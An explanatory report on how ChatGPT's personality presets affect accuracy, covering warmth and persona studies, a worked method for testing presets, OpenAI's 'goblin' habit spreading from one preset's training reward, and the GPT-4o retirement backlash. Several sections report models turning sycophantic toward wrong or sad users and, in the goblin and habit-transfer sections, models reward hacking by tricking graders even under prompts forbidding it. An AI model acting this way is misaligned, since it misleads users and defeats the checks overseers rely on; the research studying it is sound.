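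The researchers also added a sentence to the questions, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
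| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. But the increase for sad users is large, and it is the most relevant to ChatGPT's Friendly preset, since people often want a sympathetic listener when they are unhappy.

The study's headline numbers are larger than its averages. In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmer training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", and the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points. The average of 7.43 percentage points is a better guide for an ordinary question, because the models did particularly badly when users combined an emotion with a false belief. The researchers note that such messages may be fairly rare in practice.

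### Ruling out other explanations

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so warmth might not have caused the warm models' extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. This is the most persuasive control, although warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

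Length could also have explained the extra errors, since the warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877. The error rate rose by about a third of a point for every 100 characters fewer. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth still added 6.99 points.

The training also hadn't made the models less capable overall. Four of the five scored about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, while the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points. All five scored about as well as before on a set of maths problems. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

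A developer who relied on standard tests of academic knowledge, maths and refusals would have found little wrong with most of the warm models. OpenAI promises that its presets don't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules. Even if both promises hold, a preset could still lead ChatGPT to give sad users more wrong answers.

### The same warmth from a prompt

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Friendly works through a prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested prompting, by giving three of the original models the same warmth instructions in a system prompt, without extra training. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops came when the user had stated a wrong belief, and were up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama.

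These results don't give a figure for the Friendly preset. The researchers asked for empathy and validation in their prompt, whereas OpenAI says Friendly also explains trade-offs and asks clarifying questions, which might prevent some errors. OpenAI can also train a model to be both warm and accurate, which the researchers suggest as a remedy but didn't attempt in their own training examples. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the only OpenAI model in the study, from ChatGPT.

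Telling a model to keep the facts unchanged does not guarantee that it will, and this does carry over to presets. The training replies were generated with such an instruction, and the models trained on them still became less accurate. A developer who writes a warm preset therefore has to measure its accuracy, however careful the prompt is.

### Agreeable characters

Warmth is usually only one of a persona's traits. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small models play each of them. They measured the characters' agreeableness with a personality questionnaire, then sent each one 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion and asks, for example, "Don't you agree?"

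In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The link was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. In GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, more agreeable characters tended to agree less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

More surprisingly, all nine models in which agreeableness increased agreement also agreed less, on average, when playing a character than as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B had an average agreement score of 36% as a plain assistant and 5% when it played a character. Friendly could therefore agree with users more than Cynical does but less than Default. In that case, comparing Friendly only with Cynical would miss that switching to Default increases agreement.

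These numbers have two limitations. The researchers identified agreement partly by matching keywords, which could miss a character who agrees in colourful language. Many of the messages were also about ethics, politics or personal choices, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily an error.

### Experts and careless characters

Asking a model to play an expert can make its answers less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models with 12 personas, including a mathematician, a coder, a critic and a "Safety Monitor". Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

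One of their examples asks for the chance that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less. When the researchers told it to be a maths expert, it wrongly counted nine outcomes that total less than 3. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

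Expert personas did raise an AI judge's scores for writing, extracting information, and science and engineering answers, where a clear format and a suitable tone matter more. These are roughly the gains one would hope for from ChatGPT's Professional preset, although it asks for a formal manner and doesn't tell the model that it is an expert. The results are more worrying for Grok's doctor persona, which has the model claim expertise without giving it any more medical knowledge.

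Adding a persona through the prompt alone can also change how often a model refuses. The Safety Monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on a collection of attempts to trick models into breaking their rules. Villainous characters, by contrast, increased harmful outputs by 62%, according to Tang and colleagues (2025), cited by Shah and colleagues.

How much a persona changes a model's answers depends heavily on the model. Hu and colleagues found that, when given personas, models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU, and their refusal rates rose more. Two of the models had learned to reason by training on another model's answers, which removed their tendency to refuse. The Safety Monitor persona therefore had no refusal behavior to strengthen, and their refusal rate stayed at zero under every persona.

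Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, also found that the effect depends on the model. They prompted GPT-4.1, three Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 with personalities described by adjectives, such as "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". Making a model less conscientious lowered its scores for truthfulness and general knowledge and made it more prone to sycophancy. Personality prompts changed both general ability and safety scores in GPT-4.1, but in some of the other models they changed safety scores while hardly affecting MMLU scores.

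A model told to play a careless person may give careless answers because the role requires them, but no ChatGPT style involves such a role. The researchers also found that asking for a middling level of a trait changed the model's behavior, because the model already had a personality from its training. This smaller finding is more useful here, since ChatGPT's Default also has a personality prompt. Comparing Friendly with Default therefore means comparing two personalities, neither of which is a neutral standard.

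### What brevity costs

ChatGPT's Efficient preset promises answers without extra words. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested what else changes when a prompt asks for brevity. Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, responded to 200 conversation openings with a single style word, such as "friendly", "concise" or "efficient", added to the prompt. Another model then compared each answer with one written without the style word.

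The judge found the concise answer more expert than the plain one in 25.6% of comparisons, and more helpful in 23.2%. "Efficient" did somewhat better, at 37.8% and 33.8%. These are an AI judge's impressions, so a short answer could be rated less expert and still be completely correct.

Asking for both qualities didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told Llama 3 to be concise and expert, its answer beat the plain one on expertise 71% of the time, up from 28%, but on conciseness only 48% of the time, down from 81%. The answers were no longer noticeably concise. ChatGPT users may face similar trade-offs when they combine a base style with characteristic controls, for example by choosing Efficient and turning up warmth.

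*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, reports that models resisted misinformation less well when the system prompt told them to be concise. A likely reason is that a model can accept a false premise in one sentence but needs several to correct it. *Phare* also reports that 10 of 17 models were significantly worse at correcting false claims when the user sounded confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%.

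The cold models in the warmth study complicate this because they were also concise but stayed accurate. However, they were trained on complete answers that GPT-4o had rewritten, whereas a model instructed to be concise has to choose what to leave out. The Efficient preset is that kind of instruction, so it might do well on trivia, where a right answer takes one word, and worse on questions that contain a mistake.

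### When the user is the one being rude

Presets change the assistant's tone, but several experiments have varied the user's tone instead. These experiments are useful mainly as a warning that small effects of tone can be unstable.

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o 50 questions, each written in five tones. Its accuracy was 80.8% when the questions were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference equal to two of the 50 questions.

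Two months later, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reported nearly the opposite for models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Gemini's accuracy hardly depended on tone.

*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, describes a test of GPT-4 by Yin and colleagues (2024) that used eight levels of politeness. The lowest accuracy (73.86%) and the highest (79.09%) came from neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale. The rudest and politest prompts scored almost the same, at 76.47% and 75.82%. If politeness had caused the differences, the scores would probably have risen or fallen along the scale. The differences look more like the result of chance or particular phrases.

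Chance alone can change accuracy by more than a percentage point. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-4o's scores on 570 questions, run ten times in each tone. Accuracy averaged 88.70% with polite prompts and 89.04% with rude ones, but individual runs ranged from 88.25% to 89.65% for polite prompts and from 88.07% to 89.82% for rude ones. A single run of each could therefore have shown either tone ahead by up to about 1.6 points.

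### Testing one preset against Default

A fair test of a preset starts with the same questions under both styles. Suppose a tester asks ChatGPT 500 factual questions under Default and again under another preset, and gets these results, which are invented:

| | Right under the preset | Wrong under the preset |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under Default** | 390 | 30 |
| **Wrong under Default** | 12 | 68 |

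Default gets 420 questions right (84.0%) and the preset 402 (80.4%), a gap of 3.6 percentage points. The tester can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, to check whether chance could explain the gap.

The test ignores the 458 questions on which both styles were right or both were wrong, because they don't favour either style. That leaves 42 questions, of which 30 favour Default and 12 favour the preset. If the preset made no difference, each of the 42 would be equally likely to fall on either side, so the tester would expect about 21 and 21. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

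(|30 − 12| − 1)² / (30 + 12) = 17² / 42 ≈ 6.9

The "− 1" is a continuity correction, a small adjustment for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A result of 6.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009, which means that if the preset made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about nine times in a thousand. The exact version of the test, which Ibrahim and colleagues used to compare their warm and original models, gives about 0.008.

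Some questions are much harder than others, but asking the same ones twice and pairing the answers keeps that from obscuring the comparison. If the tester had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the same 84.0% and 80.4% would give a p-value of about 0.14, and most researchers would report no clear effect.

A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 6.1 points, so the true drop under the preset could be minor or considerable. A tester who compared all six alternatives with Default would also have six chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives about 0.0083. The invented result would then narrowly miss significance with the approximate test and narrowly reach it with the exact one, so there is good reason to repeat the test on new questions.

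In the warmth study, the gap was widest when users were sad or mistaken, so a test made up only of neutral trivia could easily miss the problem. The tester should include versions of the questions in which the user adds a wrong guess or an unhappy remark. The tester should also count refusals separately, because leaving them out would make a preset that declines the hardest questions look more accurate.

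Advice needs a different kind of marking, since there is often no single right answer. The tester could list in advance what a good answer should mention, such as a serious risk, and have markers check each answer against the list. The markers could also record each answer's verdict and how confidently it is stated. They should not know which preset produced an answer, although the tone will sometimes reveal it.

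### Repeats, memory and the app

Asking each question once per style leaves too much to chance, as the ten runs of GPT-4o show. The tester could ask every question ten times under each style and compare the average scores question by question. The results shouldn't be counted as 5,000 separate questions, because ten answers about the same medicine tend to be right or wrong together. It also helps to compare two sets of Default answers with each other. If they differ by three points, a 3.6-point gap between a preset and Default is much weaker evidence that the preset has an effect.

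ChatGPT's memory can spoil the comparison. Saved memories can weaken the preset, so the tester would partly be measuring the effect of those memories. ChatGPT may also draw on earlier chats, so answers given under Default could influence later answers under the preset. The tester should use a new account with memory off and no custom instructions, start a new chat for every question, and mix up the order of the presets.

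The base style may not apply in temporary chats, so a tester who used them to compare presets might end up comparing Default with Default. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, but it compared models, not presets.

The same study shows why the test should take place in the app. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send messages to the model directly. Kirgis and colleagues held 56 long conversations about conspiracies, delusions and fringe science with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions. In the app, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way, so API results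 can't simply be converted into app results.

It also helps to confirm that the preset has taken effect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used system prompts to make GPT-5.4-mini more objective or more sycophantic, and ran published benchmarks to see whether it behaved as intended before letting users talk to it. For ChatGPT's Cynical preset, reading a few dozen answers for sarcasm would probably be enough. Without a check like this, a tester who finds no difference in accuracy can't tell whether the preset is harmless or was never active.

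Finally, the tester should record the date and the model, and repeat the test after updates. Kirgis and colleagues tested an API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour had completely reversed even though its name had not changed.

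## How training ChatGPT's Nerdy style affected its other styles

A test that compares a preset with Default will miss any change that affects both. OpenAI documented such a change on 29 April 2026, when it explained why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It traced much of the habit to training for the Nerdy preset, but the creatures also appeared in answers to people who had never selected Nerdy.

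### How OpenAI traced the goblins to Nerdy

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company was checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include both words. After the model's launch, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

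Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in one preset. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as in all other traffic:

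(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Part of that gap may be due to who picks Nerdy. Fans of fantasy games might choose it more often, and they would ask about goblins under any style. OpenAI's next check avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same task.

### A reward for playfulness

The Nerdy prompt partly explains the habit of using goblin metaphors. OpenAI told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to enjoy the strangeness of the world and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages OpenAI has published don't mention creatures, and the model could follow them with puns as well as goblin metaphors.

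OpenAI had also used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. It used Codex to help compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for outputs with those words. OpenAI didn't publish how much higher, or explain why. A likely reason is that a reward for playful writing depends on visible signs of playfulness, and mentioning a goblin unexpectedly is an easy way to produce one.

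The reward may have strengthened an existing habit. Gizmodo wrote that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would mean they first appeared around April 2025, months before ChatGPT had a personality menu. OpenAI also accepts that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

### How the habit reached other styles

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions during training both with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented numbers, if mentions tripled from 20 to 60 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they would also have roughly tripled without it, from about 1 to 3.

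Training ChatGPT's Nerdy style can affect its other styles because all the presets use the same weights, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a habit rewarded under one prompt will appear only under that prompt.

OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Training rewarded answers that mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its answers then became examples for fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics as well, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

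PC Gamer reported the figures from OpenAI's chart of how often each style mentioned goblins in GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2.

| Style | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

Mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default, which is hard to reconcile with a near-equal rise during training. However, the training measurement follows samples during training, while these figures compare two finished models in everyday use, where people with different presets may ask about different things. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

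In everyday use, at least, the habit grew most in the playful and friendly styles. The more sober prompts for Efficient and Professional may have limited it, and a user of Professional could have missed it entirely.

The percentages also don't show how common the word "goblin" was to begin with. A 64% rise under Default could mean that a regular user saw it once a week or once a year. In a personal blog post, *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici points out that OpenAI left out absolute rates and confidence intervals, and didn't separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data.

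### Removing the preset and the reward

OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the withdrawal, but this could have happened even if the model hadn't changed. If Nerdy's users had moved to styles with the average rate of all other traffic, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds.

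GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had become part of the models. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with it. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so withdrawing the preset came too late to help.

OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the full instruction, which forbids the model from talking about the six named creatures, or any other animals, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo reported that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt that OpenAI published with Codex's code. The instruction became public before OpenAI had explained it, and OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without it.

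PC Gamer's Jeremy Laird called this "a band aid solution" and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, since the instruction is the only remedy OpenAI reported for that model after its training. But removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause in later models. OpenAI's report came too early to include results from a model trained entirely after those changes.

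*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal outside test that found surprisingly few mentions of goblins. The tester collected ten answers from each of five models, with and without the Codex prompt. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once without the Codex prompt, and the three newer models never did. In another test, where all the answers were words beginning with "g", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. With the Codex prompt, no model gave that answer. Ten runs are too few to contradict OpenAI's counts from real traffic, but they suggest that the habit depends heavily on the request.

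### Two explanations for the withdrawal

OpenAI said in its release note of 17 March that it was withdrawing Nerdy "to simplify options and improve response quality". It didn't mention goblins there, but six weeks later, in the April report, it listed the withdrawal first among the steps it had taken against them.

Both explanations can be true. Unwanted goblins are a problem with response quality, and removing a preset simplifies the menu. The report doesn't say when OpenAI found the cause, so the investigation may not have been finished in March. But anyone who read only the release note would have thought the change concerned only Nerdy's users. Users of other styles couldn't learn until April that training for Nerdy had affected their answers too.

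### When a trained habit stays with its prompt

Habits trained under one prompt don't always spread to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using the goblin case as one example. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example, then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts.

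Researchers used the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as one of their training prompts. After training under that line, the model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under it than under other prompts, so the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. The habit spread much more when they trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant". That model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and in 39.4% under the others.

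The researchers suggest that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which influences its answers under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that brings out a similar persona changes this shared default. They measured closeness to the default by comparing the model's internal activity under each system prompt to its activity without one. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, habits spread less when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

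If the same is true of ChatGPT, a habit trained under a plain style such as Professional could reach Default more easily than one trained under Nerdy. The researchers warn that closeness only helps predict which prompts will spread a habit more than others, not how much it will spread.

A model's earlier training also matters, which may help explain why OpenAI's goblins spread. Zhao and colleagues trained some models on a behaviour without a system prompt, and then again with one. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared, averaged over three choices of that prompt. "Reward hacking" here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

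| Behaviour | Trained under one prompt: that prompt | Trained under one prompt: other prompts | Trained under the default first: later prompt | Trained under the default first: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 67.1% | 46.1% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 78.0% | 27.0% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

Much of the 68.0% for goblins comes from the first round, which alone produced 46.4%. The second round added about 22 points under other prompts, but the same training without the first round produced only 0.4%. OpenAI's feedback loop would resemble the two-round case if the creature-filled examples went into fine-tuning without the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

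The goblin experiment used only fine-tuning, while OpenAI's account begins with reinforcement learning. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems, with a grader that the model could trick. The model tricked the grader in 49.8% of answers under its training prompt, which described an expert programmer, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. A ban like the one in Codex may therefore do little against some trained habits, even if it stops a model from mentioning goblins.

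In earlier research cited by Zhao and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) similarly reported that reward hacking learned under one system prompt continued under prompts that prohibited it. Other 2025 studies that Zhao and colleagues cite found that a habit spreads less if the training prompt openly describes it. This may be relevant because the published parts of the Nerdy prompt don't mention creatures. But describing the habit is an unreliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues tried it in their coding test, the model still tricked the grader in 23% to 45% of answers, depending on the prompt.

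*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that models trained on stories picked up behaviour from the characters who were most like an assistant. The pattern also held for personas set by a system prompt. These results are further reason to expect habits to spread most easily between similar personalities.

### Habits that would matter more

OpenAI documented a verbal habit by counting words, and its report doesn't show that ChatGPT's accuracy or safety rules changed. Mentioning a goblin in an answer about tax can be irritating without making the advice wrong. OpenAI's promise that switching personality doesn't affect ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules may still be true, but it doesn't address the fact that the word also appeared in answers to people who had never switched.

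The experiments give more reason to worry about sycophancy. The models in Zhao and colleagues' test were trained on examples that praised users who were right. Even without earlier training under the default, they confirmed users' wrong answers to a maths problem 46.1% of the time under prompts not used in the training. Some of the 46.1% may not be due to the training, because the models may have confirmed some wrong answers before it.

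Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how habits spread between subjects. They fine-tuned five models on sycophantic or unsafe answers in one subject and then asked about others. Sycophancy spread almost completely: a model trained on sycophantic legal advice was about as sycophantic on finance, security and sport. Unsafe advice spread less, but the researchers could often estimate how far from its rate in the trained subject:

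Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects, and a larger β means the habit rises faster in the other subject as it rises in the trained one. Roughly the same line fit models of different sizes and makers, but predictions for a model left out of the fit were considerably less accurate for unsafe advice than for sycophancy.

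Changing common training settings, such as how long training lasted, mostly moved a model along the line: the unwanted behaviour spread less only because the model had learned it less well. Training only the model's last three layers, the final steps of its processing, did reduce β for unsafe advice. In OLMo-3-7B, which the researchers trained on medical questions and tested on extreme sports, β was 0.82 with all layers trained and 0.69 with only the last three. This made little difference to sycophancy.

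Mukherjee and colleagues tested subjects rather than presets, so their results don't establish that training a sycophantic Friendly preset would make the Professional preset sycophantic too. But together with the results for prompts, they give developers good reason to check.

The check would have to look for habits less obvious than mentioning goblins. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay published a week after OpenAI's report, argues that people noticed this case only because the habit was a single noun, which a text search can find. A gradual change in how confident a model sounds, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, would be much harder to spot. The essay concludes that such leaks are probably far more common than the known cases. It gives no data on this, but its point about detection is convincing, since even the goblin habit went unexplained for months.

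Preventing all transfer would be a mistake, because developers also rely on it. ChatGPT should stay honest under Cynical even if most of its training in honesty happened under Default. OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues study this desirable kind of transfer in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which examines whether rewarding good behaviour in some realistic situations improves it in others.

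A developer could instead protect Default while training another preset. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty whenever training under another prompt changed how the model answered under its default prompt. With the penalty, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers mentioning goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and rose slightly, to 61.0%, under the training prompt. In the coding test, the model tricked the grader in at most 0.2% of answers under any of the four prompts and kept most of its improvement in solving the problems. OpenAI doesn't list such a penalty among its remedies for the goblins.

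## Why users wanted presets and what critics object to

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first presets with GPT-5 in August 2025, on the same day it removed GPT-4o. The protest that followed helps explain why OpenAI added more presets, along with controls for warmth, but it can't explain why the company created the first ones.

### The protest over GPT-4o

Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately after OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had lost a way of working, and others felt grief. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back, and paying users regained access to it. He admitted that removing it so suddenly was a mistake, and wrote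 that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33% after GPT-5 arrived. For Replika, it rose from 13% to 38% after the app abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else", even though OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant.

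Besides coldness, users complained about losing a companion or a tool they relied on for work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

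Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights more often than other posts (27.7% versus 14.9%), but were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Many of these users apparently objected to having no say in the change, which a menu of tones can't do much to address.

### What OpenAI offered instead

In November 2025 OpenAI made its next model, GPT-5.1, warmer by default and added more personality presets. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) compares two answers to a stressed user who wants relaxation tips. GPT-5 begins with "Here are a few simple, effective ways to help ease stress", and GPT-5.1 Instant begins with "I've got you, Ron". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) interpreted the changes as a direct response to people who had "convinced themselves" that they were friends with the older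 models.

The warmth and enthusiasm controls followed in December. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* traced them to the outcry over GPT-5, but noted that some users were already complaining about the tone of the newly released GPT-5.2.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that feedback from the model's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it could announce the retirement because "these improvements are now in place". The improvements included the Friendly style and the warmth control, so OpenAI was offering these as at least a partial substitute for GPT-4o.

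### Why Friendly didn't satisfy GPT-4o's supporters

GPT-4o supporters who spoke publicly mostly rejected the substitute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that they found GPT-5.2 comparatively cold. One supporter wrote that every model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Some were building their own versions through the API, where OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to developers.

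Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by content. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% argued that nothing available was equivalent. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. The campaign continued after OpenAI withdrew the model. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, which he compared to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe.

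The #keep4o posts don't establish how many GPT-4o users disliked the Friendly preset, because someone who switched to it and was satisfied had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag. Wu's "no equivalent" category also covers every alternative, including other companies' models, and the checks on the automated sorting are still preliminary.

One user's impression, posted on OpenAI's community forum, is more direct evidence about the settings, although it concerns a different pair of models. In the thread *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a programmer who writes fiction described filling the personalization settings to their 1,500-character limit to try to recreate the older model's manner. They wrote that GPT-5.2 was reliable for building small tools but still fell short of GPT-5.1 for stories and design, which need "emotional texture".

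One reason a preset might fail at this is that no style setting removes the newer guardrails. A user quoted in Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* complained that GPT-5.2 wasn't even "allowed to say 'I love you'".

A preset also describes a model's manner in general terms, but users know the model by its particular habits, such as how it responds to a joke or develops a plot.

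Even a perfect imitation would not satisfy some users. In a post from Lai's study, one user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." That user wanted the same individual back, and a preset can only offer similar behaviour.

Users may also have misidentified what they missed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, tested the claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder and concluded that something other than empathy had changed. If that is right, a warmth control would not address what users missed.

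Users probably also miss a retired model partly because they were used to it. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that earlier conversations can carry over to a new model, though the tone may differ. Yet people also protested against losing GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI had improved in response to GPT-4o's supporters. The complaint returned in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 and fans called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

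### Complaints, usage and preference

*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. The same group looks tiny next to OpenAI's figure of 0.1% daily use, but the two numbers don't conflict, because one counts signatures and the other measures daily use.

| Measure | Figure | Who or what it counts |
|---|---|---|
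| Petition to save GPT-4o | Over 21,000 signatures | Anyone willing to sign |
| Accounts posting #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 | People who posted publicly on X, about ten times each on average |
| Negative posts about ChatGPT on Reddit | 20% before GPT-5, 33% after | Posts by people who chose to write on Reddit |
| Daily use of GPT-4o, January 2026 | 0.1% of users | People who selected the model that day |

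Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% of users is still about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage may also understate GPT-4o's popularity among those who could use it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access, which is still a small minority.

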